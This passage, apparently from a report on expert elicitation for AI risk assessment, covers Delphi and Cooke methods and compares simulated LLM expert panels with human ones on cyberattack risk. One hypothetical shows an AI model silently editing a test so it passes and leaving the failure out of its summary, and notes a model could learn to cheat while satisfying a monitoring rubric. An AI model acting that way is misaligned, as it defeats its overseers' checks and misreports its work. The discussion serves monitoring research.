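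Interviewing experts about specific cases can bring out knowledge that they cannot state at first. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns, who could often tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, but could not say how. Going through specific cases produced a list of cues, including some that had not yet appeared in the medical literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A language model trained on everything published up to then would have missed the new cues and might have interpreted a few others as the opposite of what they meant in newborns.

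Experts who describe their work without prompting leave out a great deal. Sullivan and colleagues (2014) filmed three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway through the neck, and compared what they said with a fuller list of steps drawn from interviews. On average, the surgeons left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In later interviews, the same surgeons described 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after detailed questions.

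Good questions helped a lot, but each surgeon still omitted about a third of the steps. The study covers only three surgeons and one operation, so the exact figures may not apply to other work. The true share omitted is probably larger, because the list could not include steps that all the surgeons failed to mention.

Experts may also give reasons that had nothing to do with their decision. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice. Experts usually have better reasons for their decisions, but an interviewer can't tell from a fluent explanation whether it is the true one.

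### When a language model asks the questions

A language model could conduct these interviews far more cheaply. In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported using a tool called Anthropic Interviewer to question 1,250 professionals about how they use AI. About 97% of them felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. This is encouraging about the experience, but it is little evidence of what they left out. People can't notice that they have omitted something they don't realise they know, and the surgeons presumably thought their explanations were complete.

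One interviewee, a microbiologist, described steps that have to begin when the cells reach a particular colour. The microbiologist said that the differences in colour have to be seen and that hardly anyone writes them down. The model could record that this knowledge exists, but it still had no way to tell the colours apart.

Zuin and colleagues (2025) tested a model that questions employees to reconstruct missing descriptions of a company's data. In 864 simulations it recovered the full description 94.9% of the time, often without reaching the one specialist who had known it all. But the companies were simulated, and the missing knowledge consisted of facts that someone could state, which makes it relational tacit knowledge, the easiest of Collins's three kinds to write down. The study is good evidence that a model can work out whom to ask next, but it did not test whether a model can draw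 out the kind of knowledge the nurses had.

Experts can also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. For *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had 262 doctors write 48,562 criteria for judging a model's replies in 5,000 health conversations, and another model then applied them. Most of the criteria fit only the conversation they were written for. Replies that doctors wrote without AI scored lower than recent models' replies. The scores alone don't show whether this is because the models' replies were better or because the rubrics favor complete replies. An experienced doctor may leave things out on purpose because a worried patient can only take in so much.

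When models learn from experts' decisions, as they did from journal editors' choices in the experiment described earlier, no one has to write criteria.

### One suspicion, written down three ways

Suppose the company in the earlier example employs an experienced reviewer who reads transcripts, the records of everything an AI model wrote and did during a task. In one transcript, the model had to make a program run faster without changing its results. It reported success, and the program passed all its tests. The reviewer reads for a few minutes and says something is off.

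A colleague interviews her using Klein's method. She says she became suspicious halfway through, when a test failed, the model opened the file containing the test, and the test passed four steps later. The model had announced every earlier change before making it, but here it changed two lines without comment. She would have worried less if it had explained the change. She adds that a beginner would have started with the model's final summary, which describes everything thoroughly except the failed test.

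The interview records the cues and the order in which she noticed them. It leaves out most of her sense of how this model normally writes, which she has picked up from perhaps a thousand transcripts and can express only by calling the silence "odd". She may also be wrong about what first caught her attention.

The team then turns her answers into a rubric. A transcript gets one point if the model opens a test file after a failure, two if it changes code without explanation, and two if its summary omits a failed test. A score of three or more triggers an investigation. Anyone, or another model, can now apply her criteria to every transcript the company produces.

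The team tries the rubric on 200 transcripts she has already read. It flags 30, including 12 of the 18 she found suspicious. By her standard, it misses six and raises 18 false alarms. Most of the false alarms come from an older model that never explains its changes. The rubric leaves out the comparison with normal behaviour. The team could add "unusually for this model" to the second criterion, but whoever applies it would need to know what is usual.

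Finally, she scores 500 transcripts for suspiciousness from 0 to 10, and the team trains a model to predict her scores. This could restore the comparison with normal behaviour, because the examples include many ordinary transcripts from each model. It could also pick up cues she never mentioned. But the scores don't include her reasons, so the team can't easily tell whether the trained model is reacting to the silence or to something that tends to go with it, such as a long transcript. The trained model will also copy her mistakes, because her scores record what she suspected and not what the model in the transcript had done. To find out what it had done, someone would have to investigate a sample of transcripts, including some she thought were fine.

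All three versions are also fixed, while she continues to adapt. If the developers train their next model to do well on the rubric, it may learn to cheat while politely explaining every change. She might notice that something was off about the explanations, but the model would still get full marks on the rubric.

### Turning judgement into numbers

Risk assessors often want an estimate instead of an explanation, and they can use several procedures to get one from a group of experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone famous, and sharing reasons can show that two people understood the question differently.

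The IDEA protocol is a modified version of the Delphi method, and its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts research the question and make a private estimate, discuss their differences, and then make a second private estimate. The facilitator averages the second estimates, so the experts don't have to agree. Experts usually give the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, because people who start with a single number tend to stay too close to it.

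In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use this protocol to estimate each step of an attack. They have applied their method mainly to cyberattacks. They argue that numbers make disagreements and mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage stays flat, the assessors know they have to revise the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute.

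Both procedures normally count every expert equally. Roger Cooke's Classical Method gives more weight to experts who do better on "seed" questions, whose answers the facilitator knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. Experts score higher when their stated probabilities match how often things turn out true (calibration) and when their ranges are narrow, and so more informative.

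For example, suppose three experts each answer ten seed questions and then estimate how many out of 100 attackers would get through the second step of the biological attack described earlier. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the expert's range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. Cooke compares these proportions, *p*, with the proportions observed over *N* questions, *s*, by calculating 2*N* Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*). The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by the informativeness score.

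| Expert | True answers below, in lower part, in upper part, above | Calibration | Informativeness | Share of weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 59% | 20 |
| B | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 0.31 | 1.5 | 41% | 30 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | under 1% | 60 |

The simple average of the estimates is 37, and the weighted average is 24. Cooke's full method combines the experts' whole ranges, but the effect is similar. In the four-step attack, using the weighted average would lower the overall chance of success with AI from 5.3% to 3.5%, against a baseline of 2%. Expert C's estimate gets very little weight because C gave the narrowest ranges and the true answer fell outside them six times out of ten. The difference in weight between A and B is less convincing, because it depends on a couple of questions.

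Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe a long dispute about whether seed questions measure the right thing. Bolger and Rowe object that someone who knows little about the subject but expresses uncertainty well can outscore a real specialist. Cooke replies that expressing uncertainty well is the skill he wants to reward, and that there is no reason to think it disappears when the question changes. For AI risk, a facilitator could easily write seed questions about last month's test results, but it is much less clear that the people who do well on them would also be right about how a cult would fare in a laboratory.

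Rae and Alexander think that simply averaging experts' estimates is usually enough. If two virologists put a probability at 0.1 and 0.4 and the truth is 0.3, their errors are 0.2 and 0.1, but the average of their estimates, 0.25, is off by only 0.05. If the truth is 0.6, both estimates are too low, and the average is off by 0.35, the same as the expected error from picking one of them at random. Rae and Alexander found no evidence that more complicated ways of combining opinions, such as neural networks or "fuzzy" algorithms, make forecasts of risk more accurate.

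They are more doubtful about breaking a risk into steps. Doing so lets a company consult a different specialist on each step, and some of the errors may cancel out. But if the facilitator has drawn up the steps, the experts can only fill in numbers. In the earlier example, the virologist's most useful contribution was to point out that the test left out what stops beginners, and she couldn't have done that on a form that only had boxes for four numbers.

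### When to trust an expert's intuition

Klein had spent his career studying experts whose intuition worked, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for showing how intuition goes wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people should trust an intuitive judgement only if the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the person making the judgement has had a good chance to learn those cues, through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. An expert's confidence does not reliably indicate whether these conditions hold.

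Some work in AI risk assessment meets both conditions fairly well. An engineer who rebuilds the software around a model can see within hours whether its score on a hacking test goes up. The transcript reviewer's work meets them less well. Her cues may be regular for one model, but she gets feedback only when somebody investigates, and people mostly investigate the transcripts she has flagged. She could therefore miss the same kind of cheating for years while feeling increasingly experienced.

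Estimates of catastrophic risk don't meet either of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, which are a predictable environment and enough opportunity to learn its patterns. Attacks with biological weapons are very rare, AI systems change before anyone can learn how they behave, and a correct warning may prevent the event that would have confirmed it. A virologist may therefore have excellent intuition about which laboratory step a beginner will fail at, but hardly any about how many groups will attempt an attack. Kahneman and Klein say this unevenness is common among professionals, who often don't notice the limits of their skill.

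Rae and Alexander reached a similar conclusion from studies of safety risk. They argue that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight, but only about well-understood, local causes. For instance, an engineer can predict how a fire will spread through a building because a few physical laws govern it. Outside such cases, they find no support for the idea that being an expert makes someone's risk forecasts more accurate. In one experiment, insurance underwriters, who dealt with death rates at work, estimated them only slightly better than the public did. Experts also tend to give narrower ranges than other people without being right more often.

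It would be fairer to call experts' advantage over lay people unproven than to say that they have none. Rae and Alexander cite an earlier review of eight studies that compared the two groups, and none of the eight had measured whether the experts' estimates were accurate. Almost nobody has the data to measure this for rare disasters. A large forecasting competition did identify people who forecast consistently well, but their questions were mostly about politics, and they received feedback when the events happened.

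Rae and Alexander would like experts to spend more time describing risks and less time putting numbers on them. That would suit the virologist, whose knowledge of what stops beginners is more useful than her estimate of 0.3. But it would be awkward for a company that has promised to define measurable tiers of risk, and it would give up something Murray and colleagues value, the chance to find mistakes. A company could ask experts for both a number and an explanation, and treat the number as a summary of the explanation.

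### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

A trial from early 2025 shows how wrong skilled people can be about their own work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one (Becker et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

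The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning specialists predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38%.

The programmers had years of practice and knew how long each task had taken, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Assessors face the same problem when they estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's success that comes from using AI, because they too must compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. They also can't run 246 attacks to measure the difference, as the study did with programming tasks.

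Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and no longer found a slowdown. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both results were statistically compatible with no effect. METR thinks the real gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

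Opinions about the size of the gains remain hard to interpret. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates accordingly, which would mean that people can learn to estimate these gains better. But the staff may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. For similar reasons, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had cited in a risk report.

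METR has since relied on a wider range of evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying the company's model performance, computing power, staffing, surveys and interviews. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outside experts can't check how the team weighed it.

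### How far 272 experts disagreed

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of expert judgement on AI risk. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each risk they said they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

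Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments carried on as they were. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The published margin of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the uncertainty in that average, and individual experts were much further apart. Saeri and colleagues write that most experts expected substantial harm but that they "diverge sharply" on the chance of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no past record, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime.

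The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups are to each risk. Saeri and colleagues counted experts as agreeing on a rating if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and a majority were exactly on it. Experts agreed on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The 90% requirement is easier to meet in the middle of the scale, where answers of two, three and four all count, so the answers there must have been quite scattered.

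The experts' written reasons show that some of them were answering different questions. Under dangerous capabilities, one expert counted deaths from AI-assisted drones in Ukraine, while another worried about tools that help beginners make biological weapons. The scale added to the confusion because a loss of $50 billion fell into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", and experts had to treat permanent authoritarian rule over the world as equivalent to a million deaths.

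Three rounds of discussion could have resolved more of this than they did. The survey pre-filled each expert's previous answers, which saved time but probably made people less likely to change them. Language models also helped to summarise the experts' comments for the next round. One expert quoted a line from a summary that mentioned the view that AI lacks goals of its own, and argued against that view at length. The original comments appeared below the summary, but a busy expert might well have read only the summary, and the discussion would then have lost whatever it left out.

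The panel has other limits as a standard. Only nine of the experts who named their employer worked at a leading AI company, so few could know what such companies discuss internally. Many had volunteered, and volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

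Because the experts disagree, some of them must be wrong, but none of this shows that they are wrong as a group. An average of 21.5% can combine forecasts from people who think a catastrophe is likely with forecasts from people who think it very unlikely. The forecasts run until September 2030, when it should at least be possible to see which of the catastrophes have happened.

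## Experiments comparing simulated and human expert panels

A simulated expert panel can answer in minutes questions that take a Delphi study months, and several teams have put the same questions to both to see how closely the answers match. Most of the numerical comparisons concern cyberattacks, where researchers can check the simulated answers against human estimates and some related facts.

### How a simulated panel works

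Suppose we want to estimate how likely a criminal group is to produce working malware with help from an AI system that can solve a particular hacking puzzle. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) start by writing a briefing that describes the attack, the puzzle and the assumptions, and gives the group's chance of success without AI as 25%.

Five runs of one language model then read the briefing. Each run also gets a persona, a short description of the expert it should answer as. The personas include a malware specialist from an antivirus laboratory who reasons upwards from technical details, a former intelligence analyst who relies on what attackers have done before, and a compliance officer with professional certificates. Each run gives an estimate and its reasons without seeing the others' answers.

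Another run of the model acts as mediator. It summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them to anyone. The five panellists read the summary and revise or confirm their estimates. A program then takes the mean, or the median if a few extreme answers would distort the mean.

For example, the panellists might start at 30%, 35%, 35%, 40% and 60%, which average 40%. After reading the summary, they might move to 35%, 37%, 38%, 40% and 45%, which average 39%. The average has hardly changed, but the gap between the highest and lowest estimates has shrunk from 30 points to 10 without any new facts about malware. Human panels converge too, but a human expert can contribute something the others don't know, such as details of an attack they investigated last year, whereas five runs of one model all draw on the same training text.

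### Nine experts and five personas

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has put the same questions to simulated and human expert panels. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by governments. They asked a human panel about only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company by a moderately capable criminal group.

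The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The ransomware model required estimates of ten quantities, including the number of groups, how often each one attacks, the chance of getting through each step, and the damage. Each expert estimated every quantity for five levels of AI ability, giving a range and reasons for each of the 50 estimates. The experts then discussed their estimates in an online workshop and went through them again. SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, puts the cost at $10,000 and the time at eight weeks.

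The simulated panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with five personas. It made only one round of estimates and had no mediator, because the team had found that a second round did not noticeably improve the answers.

The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

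The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, because both panels knew the baseline. Suppose a step succeeds 40% of the time without AI. If the humans raise this to 44% and the simulated panel raises it to 42%, the two estimates are within 5% of each other, but the humans think AI helps twice as much. Comparing the increases would be a harder test and more relevant to assessing uplift.

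The disagreement on quantities matters because the risk model multiplies them. If the simulated panel's figures for attackers and for attempts per attacker are each 30% lower than the humans', total risk is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of the humans' figure, all else equal. If both are 70% lower, it is 9%. Small differences in probabilities also compound when they are all in the same direction. If each of six steps is 6% less likely to succeed, the chance that all six succeed falls to 0.94⁶, or 69%, of its original value. In the full ransomware model, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's.

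It isn't clear which panel was closer to the truth. A few very high values pulled the humans' average above the middle half of their results. The simulated experts gave low figures because they doubted that an AI system that could solve every task in Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, would necessarily be much use in a real attack. Some human experts also questioned the relevance of such tasks.

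The simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the humans did. Unlike the humans, they also did not become more uncertain as the imagined AI system became more capable. Greater uncertainty makes sense for a more capable system because nobody has seen one in use.

Too narrow a range can even make attacks look less damaging with AI than without it. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues turn an expert's answers into a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. Suppose that without AI an attack costs the victim at least $100,000, most likely $200,000 and at most $1.5 million, so the mean is $400,000. A simulated expert estimates that AI will raise the most likely cost to $220,000, but gives a range of only $150,000 to $350,000. The mean is now $230,000, so the expected damage falls by more than 40% even though the simulated expert expects AI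 to make a typical attack worse.

Similarly, the estimated risk from espionage and from ransomware against large companies was lower with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. This was partly because the ranges were narrow, but the simulated experts also argued that AI tools could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. SaferAI had no human panel for these attacks, so we can't tell whether nine human experts would have agreed.

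The language model's estimates also did not rise consistently with AI ability, and some fell when the hardest task the AI system could solve got harder. The instructions said that a system able to solve one task could also solve all the easier ones, so a more capable system should never be less useful to an attacker. Murray and colleagues suggest that the language model may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than they had when ranking them. This would not justify the drop, because the more capable system could still do everything the weaker one could. It is more likely that each run reacted to the particular task in its prompt. The humans saw all the tasks together, which made it easier to keep their estimates consistent with the ranking.

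The human experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure one-third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

In earlier experiments, Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI checked simulated experts in simpler ways. The simulated experts' estimates tracked the difficulty of hacking tasks, generally rose with AI ability, and changed in the right direction when the attackers or defenders became stronger. Jackson and colleagues consider these estimates coherent and plausible, but point out that nobody has shown them to be accurate.

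### Predicting hidden test results

Nobody can check how many ransomware groups would use an AI system that doesn't exist yet, so Lorenz and Fritz began with a related question that has a known answer: how well do existing AI agents do on three hacking tests? The tests were Cybench, BountyBench (where agents find, exploit and patch real software flaws) and CyberGym (which has 1,507 known vulnerabilities). They hid one agent's result, showed a panel the other results with short descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden result.

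For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and results was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Always guessing the average of the other results would have given errors of 12 to 20 points. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, did about as well as the first two models.

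The BountyBench correlation overstates the panels' skill. Agents patch flaws far more often than they find them, so a panel can get a high correlation by predicting that difference, even if it can't tell a good agent from a bad one. Guessing the average for each type of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within a single type of task, the panels' average correlation was 0.71.

Lorenz and Fritz then withheld the names of the agents and the tests. The correlation fell to 0.30 within each type of task on BountyBench, −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. Negative correlations can arise because hiding a strong agent's result lowers the average of the remaining results, so a panel that guesses close to that average will give its lowest estimates for the strongest agents. Describing the tests again barely helped, but naming the agents restored most of the accuracy.

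The panels therefore relied on the models' information about particular AI systems as well as on patterns in the numbers. For instance, one panellist placed an agent between two others on the grounds that its underlying model was weaker than one of theirs and stronger than the other. Such knowledge is useful but hardly tacit, since developers publish these comparisons with almost every release.

The two models probably didn't succeed by recalling memorized results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked them for Cybench results without showing them any other results, their errors were roughly three to four times larger.

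On CyberGym, the panels' largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had seen. Companies often face this situation before releasing a new model, which is when an assessor most needs a good estimate.

The panels also judged their own uncertainty poorly. Their stated ranges contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. A facilitator who treated them that way and applied Cooke's method would have to give some of these panellists almost no weight, like Expert C in the earlier example.

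### Repeating three human studies

The malware question at the start of this section comes from *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). Two panels of cybersecurity experts answered it for five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty. Lorenz and Fritz later gave the same questions to simulated panels. The human study came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have copied its answers.

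The two human panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The panel simulated with GPT-5.1 was much closer to Panel A, the human panel with the higher estimates, differing by only 5.0 points.

However, GPT-5.1 is only 5.0 points from Panel A, and Panel A is 16.6 points from Panel B, so GPT-5.1 must be at least 11.6 points (16.6 − 5.0) from Panel B. A researcher who had recruited only Panel B would have reported that the model exaggerates the danger. SaferAI's simulated experts, by contrast, came closest to the humans who gave lower estimates. When human panels differ this much, quite different estimates can each match one group of experts.

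Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Panel A by 12.8 points and generally gave higher estimates. Both models also gave much higher estimates than the humans for a task called "Unbreakable" (51% to 61%, against 30% to 39%). The human experts had pointed out that people took a long time on this task even though it wasn't very hard technically, and Lorenz and Fritz think this may explain the gap. The experts' remark, like the virologist's comment on the biology test, concerns what a test really measures.

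Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study, which Fritz had co-written, so the two projects aren't fully independent. The panel of five GPT-5.1 personas took 11 minutes and cost $11, compared with eight weeks and $10,000 for the human panel of nine.

Again, the simulated panels were close to the humans on probabilities but not on counts. These are the median estimates for the most capable AI system in the study:

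| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Groups × attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

Multiplying the medians gives only a rough total, but the two models' totals are far apart. GPT-5.1's is 30% below the humans', and Claude Opus 4.1's is 13 times as high as theirs. Language models therefore don't always underestimate quantities, although SaferAI's results alone might suggest that they do. Even two models from the same developer can err in opposite directions, since Anthropic made both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which SaferAI used.

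To try the method outside computing, Lorenz and Fritz repeated a 2019 study in which Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much the ice sheets would add to sea level. For 2050, with high warming, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 both gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human one, while Claude Opus 4.1's was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's and closer to the human figure. The gap is rather surprising because the original study may well have been in the models' training data, which should have made agreement easier.

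In all three studies, the simulated panels closely matched the human panels on questions near a known baseline but diverged from them on questions further from it. The most serious questions in AI risk assessment are of the second kind.

### What personas add

Personas are meant to stop the panellists from all making the same errors. In the ransomware comparison, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas on the same model gave first estimates 2.4 points apart on average, while the same persona on different models gave estimates 4.8 points apart.

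After the mediator's summary, the personas were only 0.5 points apart, but the models were still 4.4 points apart. An assessor who saw only one panel would not know that the same five personas, run on another company's model, had nearly agreed on a different answer. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first round of estimates and by the disagreement between models. They compare the narrow final spread to a finding by Bisbee and colleagues that simulated survey respondents' answers matched real people's on average but varied too little.

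The details of a persona also seem to matter little. For the malware questions, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialists with five identical "superforecasters", described as good at estimating probabilities but not as experts in security. The panel's estimates changed by 3.0 points on average with GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points with Claude Opus 4.1. Telling a model that it has spent ten years watching for intruders on company networks doesn't give it the memories a person would have from doing that work.

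*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested another kind of judgement and also found no benefit from personas. Human experts labelled a set of utterances separately, then agreed on a joint label for each of the 336 they had disagreed about. Language models debated the same 336 utterances, starting from the experts' original labels, and reached the experts' joint label 47.6% of the time with personas and 52.1% without. If the experts always settled on one of two original labels, choosing between the two at random would have done about as well. Some debates never reached a decision, but leaving these out raises the figures only to about 53% and 59%.

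Collins and Thorne might take this as support for their view that experts settle hard questions in conversations that a model can't reconstruct. But some of the experts' decisions may also have been fairly arbitrary, in which case nobody could have predicted them.

The models in this study also labelled utterances without seeing the experts' answers. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Different personas on the same model agreed with each other at a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90, compared with about 0.48 to 0.64 for the same persona on different models. As with the ransomware estimates, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of persona.

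Asking for reasons may make a single-model panel look even more united. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions of probability into numbers. When the models also had to explain their answers, each model's answers became more consistent, but the differences between models grew. Simulated panelists normally have to give reasons, so five similar answers from one model are weak evidence that another model would give the same answer.

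Models' answers can also differ much more than they did in Lorenz and Fritz's experiments. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026), several models answered a security survey using the same expert personas. Their answers seldom resembled one another's or those of six human experts, who also disagreed widely among themselves. The difference between the studies may be partly due to the baseline that all of Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware and malware panels received, which pulls estimates towards the same number.

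Jackson and colleagues cite work by Selby and colleagues in which giving models expert personas improved their output. But a company that wants a second opinion will probably learn more from another developer's model than from adding a sixth expert persona to the same model.

### What agreement with experts proves

People made many of the difficult judgements before either of SaferAI's panels gave an estimate. Four cybersecurity experts helped choose the nine kinds of attack. The researchers decided which steps each attack needed and which hacking test would represent AI ability. Experts also reviewed the baselines, and the researchers usually accepted their corrections. After the simulated panel gave its estimates, another expert checked them all for implausible ones.

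Much of the experts' tacit knowledge could therefore have entered the study before the language model answered anything. In the earlier example, this would be like giving a model the four steps of the biological attack and the chances of success without AI, and asking it only to adjust the numbers, after the virologist had already criticized the test.

The close agreement on probabilities shows that a language model can often give estimates similar to those of experts, once experts have decided what to estimate. This could save a lot of work, because SaferAI's nine risk models need thousands of estimates. But the agreement is weak evidence that a language model could have decided what to estimate.

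A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that most of the uncertainty comes from the design. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and they cannot say so on the form. For example, SaferAI's risk models leave out the possibilities that attacks may become far more common once criminals find them profitable and that companies may improve their defences after heavy losses.

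SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about. If the organisers asked directly for the total damage, each expert might imagine a different attack without anyone noticing. SaferAI would like to ask both kinds of question and use the answers about total damage to check the detailed model. That seems the right test, because the commenter's objection is about whether the total is right, and closer agreement on the individual steps wouldn't show that.

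The best argument for simulated panels is that researchers can test what affects their estimates. Nobody can ask nine experts to forget one page of a briefing and start again, but researchers can rerun a model without that page in a few minutes. A simulated panel's written reasons may be as unreliable as those shoppers gave for choosing between identical stockings, but researchers can still change the briefing and see whether the estimate changes.

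Lorenz and Fritz used the models' reasoning to explain why both models' estimates in the ransomware study were far below the humans'. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question asked for the average ransom over all successful attacks, but the organisers had wanted the average among victims who pay. Four of the five personas on each model had started from 30% of $550,000, which is $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten personas started within 6% of $550,000.

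The models arguably took the original question more literally than the humans did. The humans may have understood what the organisers meant because people in their field usually talk about ransoms that way, which would be a small piece of collective tacit knowledge. Or they may have started from the larger number on the sheet.

The revision round made one panel's estimates worse. One Claude Opus 4.1 persona had understood the question as the organisers intended and estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported that the panel's average was $254,000, the persona cut its estimate to $275,000, giving as its reason that the original figure was an outlier. The same persona on GPT-5.1 kept its figure and correctly guessed that some of the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. Human experts also sometimes give in to a majority, but a facilitator who knows the subject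 might notice that the outlier has a point.

The Claude Opus 4.1 personas never mentioned the $165,000 in the reasons they wrote for the panel, so finding the mistake also required the longer record of their reasoning, where the figure did appear. The low estimates were easy to spot because they were below both the humans' figures and the $550,000 baseline. A smaller misunderstanding could easily go unnoticed in a study without a human panel.

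Sometimes the reasons given for an estimate don't explain it. When GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated the number of ransomware groups, both named the same obstacles to growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. Yet GPT-5.1 estimated that the number could grow to a little under three times the baseline, and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated about 18 times. Lorenz and Fritz had another model sort 1,862 human and simulated explanations by the kinds of reasoning they contained. After accounting for the panel and the question, the kinds of reasoning explained only about 2% more of the variation in the estimates.

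Rerunning a panel can show what an estimate depends on, but not whether that dependence is justified. When Lorenz and Fritz gave the GPT-5.1 panel a few years of newer ice-sheet measurements, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. With high warming, the median for 2300 fell by a fifth, from 1,178 to 941 millimetres. They don't claim that this is the right amount, and a glaciologist would need to judge whether a few years of measurements should lower a forecast for 2300 that much.

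The simulated panels tested by SaferAI and by Lorenz and Fritz used models from 2025. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, such as lowering an estimate when the AI system gets better. But a stronger model would not change who wrote the briefing. To test that part of expert judgement, researchers would have to ask both people and models to choose the scenarios and steps from scratch, then have other experts compare the results without knowing who produced them.

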